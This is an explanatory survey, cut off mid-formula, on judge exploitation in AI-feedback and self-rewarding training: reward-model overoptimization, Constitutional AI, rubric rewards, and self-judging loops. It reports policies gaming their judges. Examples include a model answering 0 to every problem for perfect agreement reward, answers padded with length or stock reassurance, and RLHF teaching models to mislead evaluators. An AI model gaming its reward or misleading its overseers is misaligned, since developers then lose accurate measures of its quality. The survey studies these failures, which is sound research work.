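# Whether AI-feedback and self-rewarding training loops escape judge exploitation

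## What are AI-feedback loops, and how can a judge be exploited?

A large language model first learns to continue text from a huge body of documents. Developers then train it further to give useful answers, and much of this training uses rewards. The model produces answers, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. People are slow and expensive, and answer keys exist only for some tasks, so developers increasingly use a language model to supply the preferences or scores. This is called AI feedback, or RLAIF. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

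The policy is the model being trained, and the judge is the model whose scores or preferences supply the reward. The judge may be a separate model or the policy itself. Judges make mistakes, so a policy's score can rise because its answers improved or because it produces more of the answers that the judge overrates. The second case is judge exploitation, a form of reward hacking.

### How a score changes a model

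Training repeats a short cycle. The policy receives a prompt and writes several answers, which differ because it draws each word at random from a probability distribution. The judge scores or ranks them. An update then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make answers like the better-scored ones more probable. The policy learns only from the scores or rankings of its own answers, with no reference answer to imitate.

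Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does the update with pairs of answers, one that the judge preferred ($y_w$) and one that it did not ($y_l$). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the quantity that training pushes down:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

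Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability under a reference model, usually the policy before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the policy stays to the reference. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, most strongly on pairs that the policy currently puts in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model, but a judge still has to pick the winner of each pair, so the judge's mistakes can still affect training.

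*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of answers to the same question. The paper used 64 answers per question. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a score counts only relative to its group. For example, if the judge gives 1 to three of four answers and 0 to the last, each accepted answer gets +0.58 and the rejected one gets −1.73. Training then makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected one less likely. If all four get the same score, the question provides no training signal.

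Both updates depend only on differences between scores, so a judge's errors do damage only when they favour some answers over others. If the policy gets a question right one time in five, a group of eight answers has about a 17% chance of being all wrong. An answer key would give all eight zero, and the update would do nothing. A judge that accepts some but not all of them produces an update anyway, and the policy can learn from it only which wrong answers pass.

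Training usually also penalises drift from the reference model. Practitioners measure this drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more.

### Four sources of reward

The simplest loop uses a frozen judge, a separate model whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains. In Lee and colleagues' version, called direct-RLAIF, an off-the-shelf model rates each answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

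In the standard form of RLAIF, the policy is trained against a reward model that has learned from an AI labeller's preferences. Researchers give the labeller a text and two candidate answers, then record the probability it assigns to each being the better one. They do this twice, reversing the order of the answers, and average the results, because order alone affects the choice, especially in smaller models. They then train the reward model to reproduce these labels, in effect distilling the labeller into it. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which introduced the term RLAIF, used this design for its harmlessness labels. The policy is therefore exposed to the labeller's errors and any the reward model adds. The reward model also becomes outdated during training, because it learned from the initial policy's answers and the policy's new answers are less and less like those.

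A self-judge is the policy itself or an earlier copy of it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), one model answered prompts, scored its own answers out of five, and was trained with DPO on the best and worst of them. The updated model then did both the answering and the scoring. Because the judge and policy change together, each can shape the other's errors, which is called co-adaptation.

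A loop can also reward the policy's answers for agreeing with each other, without judging their quality. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) samples many answers to a question, takes the most common final result as the label and rewards the answers that match it. The labels come from the policy's current votes, so they shift as it trains. The justification is a generation–verification gap, meaning that a model recognises good answers better than it produces them. In this case, a majority answer is right more often than a single sample. Related schemes reward confidence instead of agreement. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have not settled when this kind of label-free training works.

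AI feedback can improve a policy, including when the feedback is a judgment of quality. Lee and colleagues asked human raters to compare policies with a baseline that had only learned from examples. On summaries, raters preferred the RLAIF policy to the baseline 71% of the time and the RLHF policy 73% of the time, a difference within statistical error. When raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. Direct-RLAIF beat the same baseline 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue, and in the dialogue experiment the judge was the same checkpoint from which the policy started. These results are for finished policies, so they don't show what more training against the same judges would have done.

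One reason for concern is that AI judges are biased. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. Noise largely averages out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias pushes the same way in every comparison, so training accumulates it.

### Exploitation without intent

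*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a particularly clear case of exploitation in a self-agreement loop. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, was trained on science questions and rewarded for matching the most common answer among its own samples. By step 846, it was giving 0 as the final answer to every problem. When asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams and then answered 0. When asked for the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Because all the samples agreed, the reward was a perfect 1.0.

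A policy can exploit its judge without modelling it or aiming to deceive it. Suppose a policy makes two sorts of error: untidy working that the judge accepts half the time, and neat working with a buried slip that it accepts nine times in ten. Training makes the neat errors more common because they score higher. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that the effect appears even without training, under best-of-n selection, where the policy writes n answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest. The policy's weights never change in that procedure, so selection alone can produce the effect without the policy learning any strategy.

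A little statistics explains part of this. Let the judge's score be the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Among answers whose score lies a given amount above average, true quality lies above average by only a fraction of that amount, namely

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If noise varies as much as quality does, half of the apparent gain is real. Harder selection still helps in this model, but by less than the scores suggest. True quality falls only if something else goes wrong. The most likely cause is that optimization leads the policy to produce answers for which the judge's learned patterns no longer predict quality. Answer length is the standard example. If longer answers were better throughout the judge's training data, the judge may keep rewarding length well past the point where extra words help.

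### The rise and fall of the true score

Both explanations come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the first study to measure the effect carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

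The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, peaked and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score under best-of-n by

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and under reinforcement learning by $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. By the best-of-n formula the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The fit was no mere redescription of the data: the researchers chose the formula on runs with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then held for 60,000.

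Larger proxies gave a smaller $\beta$, so the peak was later and higher. Larger policies did not exploit their proxies faster. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off either. It acted like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

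Lambert points out that this kind of overoptimization differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores from the reward model even on new prompts, but those scores are an imperfect measure of the intended goal.

The study is a limited guide to current loops. Its gold standard was a model, so it did not measure any difference between that model's preferences and what people want. Its policies were from the GPT-3 generation, which Gao and colleagues thought too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They cautioned that their laws might break down once models could do so. The curves are therefore good evidence of what selection does without deliberate manipulation, but they reveal little about the worst a capable policy could do.

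The same basic shape has nevertheless appeared elsewhere. DPO and related methods do not use a proxy reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits them when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

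In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far a proxy reward can safely be optimized given the amount of data behind it. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with more labels, because ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to the useful KL budget, however large it already is.

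### When the pass rate rises and accuracy does not

For tasks with right and wrong answers, the arithmetic of exploitation is exact. Suppose that the judge either accepts or rejects each answer. Its true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then, as Zhou sets out,

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate.

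Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 95% of the correct answers and, at first, 65% of the wrong ones. Training then shifts the policy toward wrong answers that look better, until the judge accepts 90% of the wrong answers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, of 200 | 190 | 190 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 800 | 520 | 720 |
| Pass rate | 71% | 91% |
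| Accuracy | 20% | 20% |
| Judge–truth gap (pass rate minus accuracy) | 51 points | 71 points |
| Correct share of accepted answers | 27% | 21% |

Afterwards, an answer the judge accepts is hardly more likely to be correct than one picked at random. This can happen even if the judge hasn't changed, because its false-positive rate also depends on which wrong answers it is given, and those have changed. A rate measured once before training is therefore weak evidence that the judge will stay reliable. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise caution in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a reward model's accuracy on fixed tests may not match its performance in reinforcement learning.

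A developer who sees only the judge's scores cannot distinguish the result in the table above from a large improvement in accuracy. If both of the judge's error rates had stayed at their initial values, the same rise in pass rate from 71% to 91% would have meant that accuracy rose from 20% to about 87%.

These numbers are close to real ones. Zhou trained a small Qwen model on its own verdicts on school mathematics, using an answer format that kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94% and the false-positive rate from 65% to 91%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The formula also implies that the judge–truth gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. If a policy is already right 90% of the time, exploiting the judge can produce a gap of at most ten points.

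The formula needs an accuracy, which questions of quality or values don't have. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that a model does. A false positive then corresponds to a pair of answers on which the model and people disagree, and exploitation means the policy moves toward such answers. The mechanism is the same, but the gap between the model and people is much harder to measure because people also disagree with one another.

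### What would count as escape

In the strongest sense, a loop escapes judge exploitation if the gap between the judge's scores and true quality never grows. This is almost impossible to guarantee in general. Even the weaker condition that a higher score never comes with lower true quality is very restrictive. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, except in trivial cases, this condition holds only when the score and true quality rank all policies in the same order. But a particular training run visits only a few policies, so its gap may still stay steady, most plausibly when accuracy is high and there are few wrong answers that the judge could mistake for correct ones.

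A weaker sense of escape allows the gap to grow, provided that useful gains come first. Gao and colleagues' curves show this pattern, and a developer who stops near the peak keeps a better model. But a training run may have no useful phase. In Zhou's runs, the pass rate rose from the start without a matching rise in accuracy, so there was no good point at which to stop.

In the weakest sense of escape, exploitation may happen at any point as long as someone can notice it and stop in time. Developers can save copies of the weights and go back to an earlier one, so "in time" mostly means before they release the model or use its answers to train another. Noticing exploitation requires ground truth, a measure of correctness or quality that does not depend on the judge. Gao and colleagues could see the peak only because they had the gold model, and Zhou saw the gap only by checking answers against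 a key that the judge was never given. Such a key is easy to get in mathematics. For advice, essays or moral questions, the natural substitute is a panel of people, but people are fallible judges too. Zhou cites 2025 work by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead their human evaluators.

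## Does a written constitution protect the critic?

Harmlessness has no answer key, so developers have to choose whose judgment to train on. In *Constitutional AI*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote their standard as a short list of principles, or constitution, and had a language model apply it. This replaced all human labels about harm, although people still supplied the labels about helpfulness. Outsiders can read a list of principles more usefully than tens of thousands of ratings, and its writers can revise it without collecting new human labels. It is less clear that a written standard makes the judge harder to exploit, because the policy's reward comes from the judge's verdicts and not from the text.

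### From principles to a reward

In the first stage, which used no reinforcement learning, the researchers took a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. They asked the model to critique its reply according to a principle, then rewrite it in light of the critique. They did this four times per prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. People had written 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts, and a model had generated the rest. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten replies, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

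The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten replies were generally less harmful. In large models, asking for a rewrite without any critique worked about as well. A model's stated reasons may therefore reveal little about how it applied a principle, which would make it hard to audit a judge by reading its explanations.

The second stage followed the standard form of RLAIF. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model chose between them in a multiple-choice format. Its instructions contained one principle, again drawn at random from a set of 16. Under one of these, the model had to pick the less harmful reply, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The researchers combined the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained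 a preference model (another name for a reward model) on the mixture. They then trained the policy against it by reinforcement learning.

By this point the process no longer used the constitution directly. The preference model was trained only on the feedback model's choices, which reflected that model's interpretation of the principles, and not on the principles themselves. It also stayed fixed during policy training, which added 491,142 new harm-related prompts and 474,300 new helpfulness prompts. The researchers suggested updating the preference model with new AI labels as the policy changed, but left this to future work.

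The method achieved its main aim. Crowdworkers comparing 52-billion-parameter models judged the constitutional one significantly less harmful than those trained on human feedback alone. It also almost never dodged a sensitive question, whereas the model trained on human harm labels often did. But the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer replies that engaged with the question. The raters who produced the older human labels had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion, so the comparison partly reflects the change in instructions. The constitution still had a real advantage, because the researchers could correct the question they put to the judge without paying for another set of labels.

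### What over-training did

Too much training made the replies worse in two ways. Some became overly harsh toward the person asking, and others gained stock reassurance. An over-trained model could add lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly said no, explained why, and then told the questioner that they were valued and worthy exactly as they were. The researchers recognised this as the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues had measured. A principle that favours politeness and friendliness may explain why one warm sentence scores well, but it doesn't call for repeating that sentence in almost every reply.

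They described four countermeasures. The first was to rewrite the principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive replies. This changes what the feedback model is asked, and it works only for faults that someone has already noticed. The second was to draw a different principle for each comparison, so that the preference model learned an average over 16 wordings and depended less on the quirks of any single wording. Averaging can't remove a bias that the feedback model shows under every wording.

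The other two changed how much confidence the labels carried. A preference model usually converts a difference between two scores into a probability with the function $\sigma$, the same one that appears in DPO. A label with probability $p$ therefore teaches it a score difference of

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports much better results from soft labels, which keep the feedback model's actual probabilities, than from hard labels of 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it nearly always committed to one option, and its probabilities became almost as extreme as hard labels. A 99% label teaches the preference model to score one reply 4.6 points above the other, compared with 1.4 for an 80% label and 0.4 for a 60% label. Without clamping, policies learned to give more extreme replies. Clamping the probabilities to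 between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and the final range of 40% to 60% helped more.

Clamping reduces the size of a bias without changing its direction, so an undeserved preference for reassurance counts for less against the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Much of that benefit would probably disappear under GRPO, which rescales the scores in each group. The evidence for all four measures is also thin. The researchers reported that they seemed, qualitatively, to give better and more varied replies, but did not count harsh or formulaic replies before and after each change.

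### Long and short constitutions

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked how much a constitution's wording matters. They wrote one constitution with four principles against each of five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. Their other constitution had nine principles, all variations on doing what is best for humanity. In the cleanest comparison, they labelled the same pairs of replies under each constitution and trained a preference model on each set of labels.

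With the general constitution, the preference model did almost as well on some traits, but it picked the safer answer only about 60% of the time on questions about an AI's claim to its own identity. The general constitution worked only with the largest preference model tested, which had 175 billion parameters. A preference model trained on a broader set of questions under the general constitution beat one trained on human labels at recognising ordinary harmful replies. However, these tests measured the judge on fixed answers, before any policy had optimized against it.

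Kundu and colleagues trained one policy with rewards based only on the general constitution. It performed best around step 250, then became evasive, for instance by telling people to consult human experts. Crowdworkers found it less and less helpful, and eventually less harmless too, because they had instructions to penalise evasion. Meanwhile, an automatic harmfulness score kept improving. A second policy avoided the problem. Its preference model had learned from the same comparisons plus an equal number of human comparisons about helpfulness, and Kundu and colleagues suspected that the human comparisons made the difference. If they were right, exploitation was limited by human data that favoured a different goal, rather than by better principles. They did not test whether a longer constitution alone would have delayed the decline.

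Kundu and colleagues concluded that both kinds of principle are useful, since specific ones gave finer control over particular harms. They also acknowledged that a general principle leaves its own interpretation to the model, whose reading will depend on culture, language and era. Shortening the constitution therefore transfers decisions from its writers to the judge. (Both papers concern research models from 2022 and 2023, so they are not evidence about how Anthropic trains its models today.)

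### Finer criteria

Developers can also go the other way and specify more. A rubric lists criteria for one prompt, and the judge decides whether an answer meets each of them. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the verdict $s_k$ is 1 or 0, the reward is usually

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) argues that a single overall score is noisy and depends heavily on the judge's preferences, and that yes-or-no decisions on explicit criteria are more reliable. For a question about treating a patient with severely acidic blood, one rubric included a criterion for recommending about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over four hours and another for explaining why doctors correct the acidity only partially at first.

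The rubric for that patient comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from reference answers, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. Compared with using a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A generic list of criteria used for every prompt did worse because it missed what each question required.

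The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is more trustworthy because that benchmark has an answer key. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, supplied the training reward and also graded the final answers, so any habit that misled it in training could also have raised the test score. Some of the benefit attributed to rubrics also comes from the reference answers, which supply outside information about what a good answer contains. In a follow-up experiment on HealthBench, training with plain ratings led to a score of 23.9%. Adding only a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, adding only a rubric raised it to 32.0%, and adding a rubric written from a reference answer raised it to 35.9%.

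With longer training, the training judge's scores can rise while a stronger judge's scores fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on rubric scores from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions from outside the training set. On hard medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest policy peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness between the judges cannot explain why one score fell while the other rose. The stronger judge's errors may have changed as the policy did, though Yang and colleagues also found that the policy's answers became more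 uniform and template-like.

### When the judge misreads the rubric

A policy can exploit a rubric by earning credit for criteria it hasn't met, or by meeting the criteria while getting worse at whatever they leave out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. The team, which included three researchers from *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, as the judge. To check the judge's verdicts, they gave the same answers and rubrics to a panel of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

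The main measure, calculated every 25 steps, was the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. Judges without the rubric also compared the final policy's overall quality with the starting model's on a scale of 1 to 7.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 83% | 92% |
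| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality, medical | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

With the weaker judge, most of the apparent improvement late in training came from credit the judge gave wrongly. The policy also got worse on HealthBench, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising when training ended.

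Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36%, the judge accepted part of a criterion that had several parts, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, it treated something the answer left unstated as stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the kinds of answers that judges already misread, rather than new kinds.

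These results both support and limit the argument that a policy optimizes against the judge's reading rather than the text. Both sets of runs used the same rubrics, so only differences in reading can explain why exploitation grew under one judge and not the other. But the stronger judge read accurately enough to keep this kind of exploitation roughly level, at least for a small policy over a training run of this length, so misreadings do not inevitably become growing exploits. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their panel is itself made of models.

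How quickly a policy exploits a judge's bias depends partly on what the policy already tends to write. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a rubric judge by adding a bonus whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to accompany good answers early in training. In the other two settings, Wang and colleagues suspected that the policy had rarely produced the feature, which would have left training little to reinforce. Training with an unbiased judge raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Because the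 researchers planted the biases, the experiment measures how readily a policy exploits a bias, not how often rubric judges have one.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Applying the rubric more accurately does not help a judge catch faults that the rubric never mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained against the stronger judge and asked the three panel models to compare it with the starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. On the 7-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

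The likely explanation is that most criteria reward an answer for containing something. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight in a sample of 12,956, while those that penalised falsehoods or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of content-rewarding criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalising criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational. The imbalance is not limited to machine-written rubrics, since 76% of the weight in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics also goes to things an answer should contain.

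*QUBRIC* (2026) reports a similar result from a different experiment, in which two-thirds of the criteria required specific facts. Over training, answers grew 56% longer, hedging more than doubled, and the policy increasingly failed to follow instructions about what not to do.

The obvious repair, adding prohibitions, is hard to do well. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics included "pitfall" criteria, and removing them left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggested that a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make. It is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead, ramble or sound too sure. Broad principles like those in *Constitutional AI* avoid this problem because the judge compares whole replies and can object to a fault that nobody listed. But they rely more on the judge's own preferences, so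 switching from rubrics to principles replaces errors of omission with errors of interpretation unless the judge or the text also improves.

### Repairing the text and the reading

Several groups have tried to improve rubrics before training starts. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) revised them by comparing pairs of excellent and varied answers, so that the criteria could separate good answers from even better ones. Policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the revised rubrics held their gains for much longer, though overoptimization still appeared late in training. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs defects before reinforcement learning, on the grounds that remedies applied during training leave a faulty rubric unchanged. Repairs made in advance can only cover faults that someone anticipates. *CARE* (2026) instead revises the criteria during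 training as new exploits emerge.

Other work tries to make judges more accurate. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. The judge writes specific, non-overlapping criteria before seeing what the agent did, so it can't tailor them to the agent's behaviour. A separate check looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping basket, because the criteria can't list them all. The judge wrongly accepted 1–8% of failed attempts, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier systems. This is strong evidence that careful criteria help a judge assess a fixed set of attempts, but the paper does not report what happens when an agent trains against the judge.

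Some criteria don't need a judge's opinion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model extract a value, such as a number or a time, from each answer to a question about an image. Ordinary code then compared that value with the correct one. The extracting model never saw the correct value, so it could not copy it. On answers designed to fool the system, this lowered the false-positive rate from 21.2% to 18.0%. When the extracting model was shown the correct value, the rate rose to 22.4%. The improvement is modest, and it depends on criteria with checkable answers, which questions of tone or values seldom have.

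Yang and colleagues kept the rubric and judge unchanged but made the target less predictable. At each training step, they removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. *Constitutional AI* also drew principles at random, but it averaged the draws into a single fixed preference model, whereas this method changes the target throughout training. The method barely affected the best score that policies reached, but it reduced the later decline. On science questions, the largest policy lost 18.0 or 16.4 points from its peak with criteria removed, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric.

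If decline is only delayed, a developer needs to know when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a signal that requires no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if the rubric were in its prompt. In every run, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. But the panel's score was also based on the rubric. With the stronger judge, the signal improved until the last checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric rated the resulting policy worse than the model it started from.

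## Does a self-judge improve along with the policy?

Better criteria can slow exploitation, but a frozen judge does not improve while the policy trains. Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, saw this as a limit on progress, along with the quality and quantity of the human preferences used to train a reward model. They proposed using one model as both policy and judge. Judging an answer is a task that a prompt can describe, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at judging, and could then provide better rewards for the next round of training. They expected the effect to level off eventually.

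If a self-judge does improve along with the policy, it has an advantage over any frozen judge, because a judging error that the policy exploits in one round may be gone by the next. The risk is co-adaptation, in which an update that makes the policy's outputs worse in some way can also make the judge less likely to penalize that flaw.

### One round of the loop

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. People had ranked the answers in the judging examples but had not scored them out of five or explained their rankings, so the researchers had a model write the scores and reasons. They kept only the examples in which the model's scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking.

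In each round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the current model wrote four answers to each. The current model then scored every answer out of five, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because its scores varied between attempts, it scored each answer three times and the researchers took the average. The answers with the highest and lowest averages became a preference pair, unless they tied, and the other two were not used. DPO then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. All the scoring came before the training, so the judge changed only between rounds.

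Besides the human rankings at the start, the loop also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to decide when to stop each round. Every 200 steps, Claude 2 compared the latest answers with those from the previous checkpoint. These checks may have limited exploitation as well as ordinary overtraining.

### Better verdicts, longer answers

The main results are mixed. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The last four rows of the table come from tests with answer keys.

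| | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Mean answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
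| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |

The judge improved without any new examples of judging, which is the transfer Yuan and colleagues had hoped for. But most of the gain came from the human-ranked examples, which had already raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-rewarding added 3 points. When the researchers left those examples out, the model scored most responses a 4, which left only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, and the policy improved much less.

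The agreement test also used answers written by people, so it could not show whether the judge had become better at assessing the policy's own answers, which were the only ones it rewarded.

The policy's answers also became 2.3 times as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that this might explain some of the extra wins, since judges tend to favour longer answers. They attributed the lower benchmark scores to training prompts that had little to do with those tests. The final GSM8K score was still slightly above that of the original Llama 2. Exploitation would produce the same pattern, but the declines don't prove that it occurred. The researchers left open whether reward hacking could occur in their loop.

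A later rerun separated length from quality more clearly. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, put Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, through three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, and its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for the grader's bias toward longer answers. That rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round, then fell to 24.0% over the next two. By this measure, the second and third rounds made the model worse, and the total gain was half a point instead of 12 points.

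### Judging the judgments

Ordinary self-rewarding trains the model only to answer, in the hope that its judging will also improve. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to train both. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers picked the answer whose scores varied most and had the model, now acting as a meta-judge, compare the judgments of that answer in pairs, in both orders. They converted the wins into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and used the highest- and lowest-rated judgments as a DPO pair for training the judge.

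They also dealt with length directly. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the best and worst scores for a prompt, every answer that scores at least

$$(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min}$$

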